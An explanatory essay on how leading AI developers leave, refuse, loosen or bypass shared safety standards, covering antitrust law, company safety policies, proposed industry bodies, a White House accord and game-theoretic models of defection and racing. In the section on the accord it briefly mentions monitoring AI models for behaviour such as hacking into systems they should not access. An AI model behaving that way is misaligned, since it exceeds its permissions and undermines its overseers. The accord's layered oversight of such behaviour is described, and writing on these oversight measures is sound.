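# Defection of dominant developers from shared safety standards

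## Shared safety bodies and the forms of defection

A safety body is an organisation, private or public, that sets common safety rules for competing producers. Shipping, motor racing, nuclear power and chemicals all have them, and AI companies have begun to build their own. Each member accepts a burden, usually in time or money, on the understanding that the others will too. A firm defects when it leaves the body, refuses to join it, or stops following the rules while others still follow them. Defection matters most when the firm is a leading developer, meaning one so large that its departure would change what the other members do.

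AI companies compete on speed, and safety testing takes time. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to go faster. A common rule is the obvious remedy, since no company loses ground if they all have to wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write such rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

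### What a safety body does, and why firms obey it

A safety body at full strength writes rules, tests products against them (or hires someone who does), certifies the products that pass, and disciplines members that break the rules. Many bodies do much less. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports safety research through a fund and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information between companies, so its members have little to defect from. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the sharing works.

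A safety body needs some source of power to discipline its members, and that source determines what a firm escapes by leaving. The simplest source is a contract that lets the body fine, suspend or expel members. Felstead discusses a scheme of this sort by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers hire a third party to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The developers promise to tell one another when a model fails, and to pause certain work until the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The weakness is that a contract binds only those who sign it, and often only until they give notice.

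Reputation is an even weaker constraint. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, have joined six governments in backing the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it is not yet clear how these commitments will be enforced. For now, a signatory that ignored them would risk little more than embarrassment.

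A body has far more power if firms cannot sell without its approval. Where customers or insurers insist on a certificate, the body can shut a firm out of the market without going to court. Governments can create the same pressure. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. A developer could still reject those rules, but it would lose access to those markets.

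The last source is statute. A law or regulator can bind a firm whether or not it belongs to the safety body, but in the United States such obligations cover AI safety only partially. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. At the federal level, the administration has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, and the bills in Congress that would make audits and pre-release evaluations mandatory have not become law. A large developer that quit a private body would therefore still have to publish its safety framework and report critical incidents in California, but it might not have to test as the body demanded.

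### Five ways to defect

Suppose that a body requires thirty days of outside testing before any member releases a new model.

The most obvious form of defection is open exit. For example, a developer might resign from the body and release its new model a few days later with no outside testing. Everybody can see this happen, so the other members and the public at least have a chance to respond.

Refusing to join attracts less notice than leaving, because no single event marks the refusal. A developer that never joined releases its model as soon as training ends, while members with comparable models wait out their thirty days. This puts those members at much the same disadvantage as an exit would.

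Quiet non-compliance is the form of defection that a safety body may never discover. For example, a member might submit an early version of its model for testing, train it for another month, and release the later version under the early version's certificate. The firm keeps the reputation that comes with membership without meeting all of the requirements. Other members may keep complying for a long time, wrongly believing that everyone else does too.

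A firm can also weaken the rules from inside. A week before its own model is ready, for example, a member might use its seats on the rules committee to cut the thirty days to three. This form fits the ordinary idea of defection least well, since the firm breaks no rule and remains a member. It belongs here because it frees the firm from a restraint it had accepted, as leaving would have, and frees the other members too.

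Bypass means going around the body by acting alone, founding a rival body, or appealing to government to overrule it. For example, a developer whose model fails the tests might persuade a minister to declare the model fit for release, then ship it on the minister's authority. The developer may remain a member throughout. But the body no longer has the final say over release, and other members that fail a test will know they can try the same.

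A firm that threatens to leave a safety body, unlike one that actually leaves, keeps its vote and its certificate, and it may still get the rule changed. If the threat succeeds, nobody has resigned and every member complies, but the rule is weaker than it was. Counting resignations would therefore miss this damage to the safety body. The strength of the threat depends on the firm's outside option, which is what it would get if it left.

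The effects of an exit also depend on whether the developer leaves for laxer or stricter rules. Most of the worry concerns laxer rules, but a developer might leave because it thinks a thirty-day testing period is too short and prefers to test its own models for ninety days. Its products then get safer, though the body loses the member most likely to vote for tougher rules, so the effect on the rest of the market is harder to predict. Firms have every reason to claim that they left for stricter rules. A simple check, in principle, is whether the firm's next release would have passed under the rules it left.

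### Why size matters

The rules usually survive when a small firm leaves, but may not when a leading developer does. Suppose one developer has 40 per cent of sales, four others have 15 per cent each, and all five belong to the body. Each will accept the thirty-day delay as long as the members together hold at least 70 per cent of the market, because below that too many customers can get a newer model elsewhere. If one of the smaller firms leaves, the remaining members still hold 85 per cent and keep the rule. If the large firm leaves, the other four hold only 60 per cent and drop the rule too.

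These conclusions depend on the 70 per cent threshold, which nobody would know in a real market. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the largest firm could leave without ending the rule, so it would not be a leading developer in the sense used here, however large its sales. If it were 90 per cent, any one of the firms with a 15 per cent share could end the rule by leaving. A firm's power over a safety body therefore depends partly on how firmly the other members are committed, and a body with hesitant members has more leading developers than its market shares suggest.

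Sales are also a crude measure of size in AI. A company with modest revenue and the most capable model may put more pressure on its rivals than a bigger company with a weaker one. Large members also bring things the arithmetic leaves out, such as fees and engineers who understand the tests. A small firm's exit can still do harm when the rule survives, since other firms' compliance gives limited protection against a dangerous model.

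### Agreements, single firms and competition law

A safety body is an arrangement between competitors, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to police such arrangements. The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and Section 2 outlaws monopolization. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that the Supreme Court long ago limited Section 1 to unreasonable restraints, though read literally it would prohibit even an ordinary business partnership.

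Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. They condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids per se, which means that they will hear no justification. Felstead adds agreements to restrict output, which ought to worry a safety body because a rule that delays releases fairly literally holds back output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The FTC also asks whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits. Fewer accidents do not obviously count as a benefit to competition, so a safety body would do well to show that its rules also help the market work, for instance by letting buyers compare products that they could not judge for themselves.

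Antitrust penalties are severe enough to make company lawyers cautious. The FTC lists criminal fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, up to ten years in prison for individuals, and private suits for triple damages. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations, so a safety body that acts in good faith faces more risk from civil suits than from prosecution.

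Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. The FTC explains in its guidance on boycotts that any company may refuse on its own to do business with another, but that the same refusal may be illegal if competitors agree on it. Felstead makes the same distinction for pauses in AI development. A developer that chooses to pause under public pressure runs little legal risk, but developers that contract to pause together run a considerable one, even if the pause is identical. Rivals that merely watch one another and act alike have not made an agreement, since US courts have refused to treat that kind of tacit coordination as a breach of Section 1. By the same reasoning, Section 1 should not apply if three developers leave a safety body in the same month, each for its own reasons.

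Section 2 covers what a single firm does on its own. Monopolization requires that the firm have monopoly power and have gained or kept it by improper conduct, but the section also bans attempts to monopolize, so it can apply to a firm that does not yet have that power. The FTC describes monopoly power as "significant and durable market power". Courts typically do not find it where a firm has less than 50 per cent of sales, and some have required a much higher share. A leading developer is therefore not necessarily dominant in the legal sense, which means having enough market power to bring special duties. The 40 per cent firm in the example above could wreck the thirty-day rule and still fall below the usual threshold. This may change as the industry matures. Felstead cites a RAND analysis that found features of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose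 models on which other products run, though others dispute that the market is so concentrated.

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the same division between agreements and single firms. Article 101 prohibits agreements that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". It also covers "decisions by associations of undertakings" (roughly, firms), so a safety body's rulebook can infringe the article without proof of a further agreement among the members. The treaty's examples of prohibited conduct include agreements to limit or control technical development, which could cover an agreed pause.

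An agreement is a restriction by object if it is harmful enough by nature that nobody has to prove its actual effects. The American per se rule also requires no proof of effects, but it has no equivalent to Article 101(3), which permits an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and not allow the firms to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings", so several firms can hold a dominant position together, and holding one is not itself prohibited.

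### When the body, or the walkout, looks like a cartel

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. LexBlog's *antitrust group boycotts my competitors are conspiring against me* (2018) notes that US courts condemn some boycotts per se and weigh others under the rule of reason. Calling conduct a group boycott therefore does less to settle whether it is illegal than calling it price-fixing does. Both a safety body and a group of firms leaving it can come close to the definition of a group boycott.

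The members of a safety body are competitors who agree on when they may release products and, if customers care about the body's certificate, on who else can sell. The FTC accepts that reasonable professional codes usually do more good than harm, but it has challenged a code that discouraged store planners from offering free or discounted design work, and rules that kept low-cost property brokers off popular home-sale websites. According to the FTC, excluding outsiders from a shared benefit does harm when the members have a significant market presence and others find it hard to compete without that benefit. An effective safety certificate would fit this description rather well, and the legal risk grows with the certificate's value. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulation. Fladgate's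 *AI Round-Up* (2026) takes his concern to be that coordination could entrench the few firms already at the frontier.

Suppose several leading developers agree to resign on the same day and stay out until the body cuts its thirty days to ten. They too are competitors acting together, and they are withholding cooperation to get better terms. The closest case in the FTC's guidance concerns trial lawyers in the District of Columbia, who jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the District raised their fees. The FTC ruled that the stoppage was an illegal boycott, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1990.

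The comparison is imperfect. The lawyers wanted a higher price for a service they sold, whereas the developers would want a looser rule from a body that is not their customer. A court might or might not find that difference decisive. Joint walkouts are a real possibility, since most of the Formula One teams threatened in 2009 to leave together and start their own championship. A developer that leaves alone largely avoids the legal problem if it neither has monopoly power nor is trying to gain it. It therefore has a legal reason to leave first and hope that the others follow without any communication between them.

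## Which AI developers have joined, refused or loosened common rules

Few bodies have had real rules for AI developers, so developers have rarely defected by openly leaving one. They have mostly defected by declining to sign agreements, rewriting their safety policies, or making promises that outsiders cannot check. In 2026 three leading developers began planning a stronger body, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia came out against new AI rules before that body had written any.

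### Refusing the EU's code of practice

The clearest refusals concern the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and they can follow the code to show that they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers topics such as risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents.

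Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did Cohere, Aleph Alpha and some smaller companies. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. When Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign, he warned that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and criticized the copyright chapter in particular as overreach.

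The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, so Meta and xAI are still bound by it. Its duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Since then, Meta has had to show by its own methods that it meets every duty. xAI can rely on the code for safety, but has had to use its own methods for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information and for access to their models, and it can now enforce those requests with fines. Models released before August 2025, including Meta's older Llama models, have until August 2027 to comply.

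By refusing to sign, Meta kept its choice of how to comply, but it faces closer scrutiny and has a less certain defence. How much this disadvantages Meta depends on how strictly the Commission enforces the rules, which will become clear only from its enforcement decisions. xAI's position is less of a defection than it appears, because the company accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the two chapters least related to it.

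### Safety policies that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the closest the industry has come to a common rule on when to stop. But each company writes its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can loosen them without breaking the Seoul promise.

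Anthropic has made the most striking change. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to developers with weaker protections. The argument is coherent, but almost any member of a safety body could use it to justify leaving.

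Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, already included an exception to its pledge. Anthropic wrote in a note that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

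Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they protect society only if everyone adopts them. Google's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The framework doesn't require any particular event before Google can hold back, and Google does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than other developers'.

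Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, includes the comparison with rivals in its definition of danger, so it has no separate clause about them. Meta says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that adds nothing to what people can already do with another developer's model does not meet the test, however dangerous both models are.

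Suppose a small developer releases a model that gives real help with making a biological weapon, with almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then weaken its biological safeguards, provided it said so and stayed stricter than the small developer. Google could treat the release as a reason not to follow some of its protocols. Meta might not have to announce anything, since its model would no longer uniquely enable the attack. Under these clauses, one reckless release by a firm with hardly any customers could lead several leading developers to loosen their safeguards, whereas in the earlier example of a thirty-day testing rule, only a firm with a large market share could bring the rule down by leaving.

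The clauses are not unreasonable in themselves, since one company's refusal to sell a dangerous capability does little good if that capability really is available everywhere. But each company judges for itself whether that point has arrived, usually while it has a model waiting for release. OpenAI's conditions at least require it to tell the public, whereas Meta could relax its requirements entirely within a risk assessment.

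### Promises that outsiders cannot check

The best evidence on quiet non-compliance comes from eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven developers signed them in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model).

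In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

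These scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they have done. A company scores zero if it guards its weights well but doesn't say so, and there is a good reason not to, since publishing security details can help attackers. A company could also score high mainly because it is good at publishing. So the study does not show that eleven companies broke their promise, but it does show that two years after the companies made it, a careful outsider could not tell which of them had kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

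The next round of federal commitments was even harder to check. In early August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary scheme for government review of the most capable ("frontier") models. A developer can hand over a model for up to thirty days before release, during which its own staff may have limited access. The administration decided not to publish the scheme. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition.

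If a company released a powerful model without a review, outsiders would not know whether it had ignored the scheme or the scheme did not cover the model. Nolan also reports that the scheme appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some observers think this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will move to closed models that have informal government approval.

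### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA began as a proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He published it on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). Hassabis wanted a US-led body that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding should "mostly come from industry", because the body would need world-class engineers and a lot of computing power.

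Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a safety standards body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) had reported on 2 September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publicly arguing for industry-led standards alongside government oversight, which they said could prevent a competitive "race to the bottom".

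At first the companies wanted the government involved. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, which relays reporting by The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two accounts are broadly compatible, particularly if Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body, as he reportedly did according to Hadas Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

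Meta's stated reason is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, with no private or public body governing them all. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) contrasts this position with that of the three companies planning the body. Huang publicly criticized the warnings behind the plan, calling them "irresponsible" and saying that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Nvidia also has a commercial reason to dislike talk of a slowdown, since it sells the chips developers use to train their models.

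Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump comes close to bypass, except that the body did not exist yet and Meta had not agreed to join it. Objecting so early may well have been more effective than leaving later, because a company that leaves an established body has to persuade governments and customers to give up something they already rely on. Zuckerberg only had to help stop an executive order that Trump had not signed.

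李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. They went ahead with SAFA, a body that would have no government oversight. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. By late September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of that work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

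SAFA's membership was just as unsettled. 李 says the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how a private body would apply standards to a company that had declined to join it, and Stan says nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA somewhat overstates SAFA's authority. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, whereas Meta could ignore SAFA and still legally sell its products.

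Other companies worry more about SAFA's founders than about its weakness. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere's record partly supports him. It signed the whole EU code and backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, so it appears to object to rules written by its largest competitors rather than to rules in general. Gomez spoke before SAFA had a published rulebook or a list of members, so his charge is a prediction about how the founders will use the body.

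SAFA had probably not launched by early December 2026. The Information reported that the launch was planned for the end of the year or early 2027. A news aggregator reported in October that the body already existed, but it most likely mistook the plan for a launch. In late September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and arguing over whether to do its own testing, so a launch within a few weeks would have been remarkably quick. Reuters's account of a White House meeting with all three companies on 3 December describes auditors that each company will hire for itself and does not mention SAFA. OpenAI has confirmed the talks, but nearly everything else known about SAFA comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, so the details may change before it launches.

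### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information described SAFA, all three of SAFA's planners signed a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its signatories are President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

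*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company promises. The company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as hacking into systems they should not access. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

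Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it also names no common auditor or single method of testing. A company can therefore pick the auditor most likely to pass it, a practice known as verifier shopping. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

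The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favorable to the Accord. It regards companies' freedom to choose their auditors as an advantage because it avoids the usual drawbacks of government licensing. It also argues that the Accord is more enforceable than it seems, because the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public promise. That might work against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses. It is also unclear whether the administration wants the FTC to try. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

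Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force the White House set up to oversee AI policy adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and agreed on dates, which Reuters reported from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

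The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will find it harder to claim that it is making progress. The order is odd, though, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably test against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the Accord "nonbinding", so a company that missed every date would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House.

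### What the signatories wanted and what they signed

Several of the signatories had spent September asking for a good deal more than this, while Meta and Nvidia had wanted rather less.

| Company | Position before signing | Nearest equivalent in the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A slower pace of development, and outside evaluators with permanent, employee-level access | An outside auditor that the company chooses, and nothing about pace |
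| Google | A US-led body to test the most powerful models before release | Regular meetings to develop standards |
| OpenAI | Formal US safety standards and a regulatory body | A remark that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |
| Meta | Each company responsible for its own products, without industry-wide coordination | The same principle of company responsibility, though with regular joint meetings |
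| Nvidia | No new AI regulation | No new legal duties |

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also signed, had endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". Amodei had wanted the companies to coordinate on pace as well as testing and had asked for an antitrust waiver so that they could, but the Accord does not grant one.

On the main question, the text is closest to Meta's position. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its starting belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each of the four layers sits inside a single company or reports to one. No company has to wait for another, submit to a common test or accept a rival's objection. Of the requests in the table, the text comes closest to meeting the one for outside auditing, but an auditor who visits on the company's terms is a weaker check than an evaluator permanently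 based at the company.

The signatories may not regard the matter as settled. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start", and Amodei said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. The Accord did not require Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to give up SAFA. If SAFA does qualify auditors, the three could agree to use only auditors that meet its standard, which would fill some of the Accord's gaps.

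The Accord has wider membership in return for weaker terms. Meta refused the EU code and opposed a common standards body, and the planners did not expect SAFA's first evaluations to cover the company. But Meta has now signed a promise, along with its main American rivals, to hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

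## What a leading developer gains and loses by leaving

A firm that leaves a safety body saves the cost of following the rules and may overtake rivals that still follow them. But it gives up the benefits of membership, and its rivals may drop the rules too, which would leave everyone in a faster and more dangerous race. Whether the firm gains by leaving depends heavily on how likely its rivals are to do the same.

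### When leaving pays

The thirty-day testing rule again serves as the example, with all gains and losses in units of $100 million. Whatever its rivals do, a developer that leaves saves c, the cost of compliance, which includes fees and engineers' time.

If its rivals stay bound by the rule, the developer also gains g, because it can release each model a month before they could release an equivalent one. If q is the probability that the rivals also leave, this gain is worth (1 − q)g on average.

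If the rivals do follow, nobody tests and nobody has a head start. The developer then suffers a loss, D, which includes the extra spending needed to keep up and the higher risk of a disaster that would hurt the developer along with everyone else. On average this costs it qD. Finally, it forgoes x, the benefits of membership, such as a certificate that customers trust. The developer leaves if

c + (1 − q)g > qD + x

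Suppose c = 1, g = 4, D = 10 and x = 1. The left side is then 5 − 4q and the right side is 1 + 10q, so the developer leaves if q is below 4/14, or about 0.29.

A small firm might put the chance that others follow it at 0.1, so it expects to gain 4.6 and lose 2 by leaving, and it leaves. A leading developer might put the chance at 0.6, so it expects to gain 2.6 and lose 7, and it stays. The difference comes entirely from q, the chance that others follow. The leading developer is large enough for its exit to bring down the rule, and for the same reason it has the most to lose by leaving.

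If g rises to 12, the threshold rises to about 0.55, so more firms would leave. In AI, a larger g could mean that the first company to reach some capability keeps most of the market, or that it can use its new model to build the next one sooner. At 12, the leading developer still stays, but narrowly, and would leave if g rose above 15.

If g returns to 4 and x rises to 3, the threshold falls to about 0.14. x could be larger if insurers or government buyers dealt only with members. The small firm would still leave unless x reached 3.6.

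The numbers are invented, and a real developer could only guess at its own numbers. The inequality also assumes that the rule remains in force if the developer stays, which a nervous member might doubt.

### Why some cartels hold together

Economists have studied the same temptation in cartels, whose members cut output to raise the price. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of n identical firms, k of which form a cartel and set the price. The other firms, known as the fringe, sell as much as they like at that price. Fringe firms always earn more than members because they get the high price without cutting their output.

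This seems to doom every cartel, but a member that leaves also pushes the price down. Write πd(k) for a member's profit in a cartel of k firms, and πc(k) for the profit of a firm outside it. The cartel is internally stable, meaning that no member wants to leave, if

πc(k − 1) ≤ πd(k)

The left side is what a member would earn outside a cartel that its own exit had shrunk. The cartel is externally stable, meaning that no outsider wants to join, if

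πd(k + 1) ≤ πc(k)

d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that some cartel always meets both conditions if the number of firms is finite. They also gave an example with simple demand and cost curves, in which the only stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms.

The figures here assume those curves and five firms, with profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 under ordinary competition. In a cartel of all five, each firm earns 133, but a firm that left would earn 142. The other four would then earn 119 each, and one of them could earn 121 by leaving. The three remaining members earn 110 each and stay, because another exit would lower the price so much that the leaver would earn only 109. With three members left, all five firms earn less than they did in the full cartel.

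The fall in price plays the same role as qD in the leaving inequality. In an industry of countless tiny firms, no single exit moves the price, so no cartel is stable. This is mildly encouraging for a safety body in frontier AI, where there are few developers and each exit matters. But the example suggests that the body might end up with a stable core much smaller than the industry. The number three has no special meaning because it depends on the curves.

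Unlike a cartel, which harms its customers, a safety rule may protect them, but a member's reasons for leaving are similar in both cases. The model assumes that all firms are identical, so it cannot show how a large member differs from a small one.

### Why the largest member pays more

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson examined how differences in size among a group's members affect the supply of collective goods. A group cannot withhold these goods from any member, however little that member contributed. Olson argued that the member with the most to gain will often provide the good on its own, and the others then have little reason to add to it.

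Suppose a shared testing laboratory costs 10 and brings the five developers a total benefit of 30, divided in proportion to their sales. The developer with 40 per cent of sales gains 12, so it would pay for the whole laboratory if it had to, but a developer with 15 per cent gains only 4.5 and would not pay for it alone. The small firms can therefore wait for the large one to pay. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones.

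A leading developer may therefore have a larger c than other members. In the numerical example, it would stay until c reached 5.4, more than five times the small firm's cost, so an unequal burden does not by itself drive it out. The burden may still affect the rules. Olson showed that a voluntary group provides too little of a collective good unless its members split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much they benefit from it. A leading developer that pays for most of the testing might well stay in the body but vote against more testing.

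Olson also doubted that a large member could gain much by threatening to contribute less, since it would suffer more than the small members if it carried out the threat. This argument is less convincing when applied to AI developers, because a developer that leaves a safety body may take customers from the members that stay, while Olson's large member gains nothing at the others' expense when it stops contributing.

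### How a race erodes safety

The size of g depends on how much a developer can gain by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

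Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

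s = μ/(en)

or at total safety if this exceeds 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each worries less about the danger that it would create as the winner. A higher μ has the opposite effect, because capability then matters more to the outcome and cutting corners buys less of an advantage.

Information makes matters worse. When μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

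| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a high μ), adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

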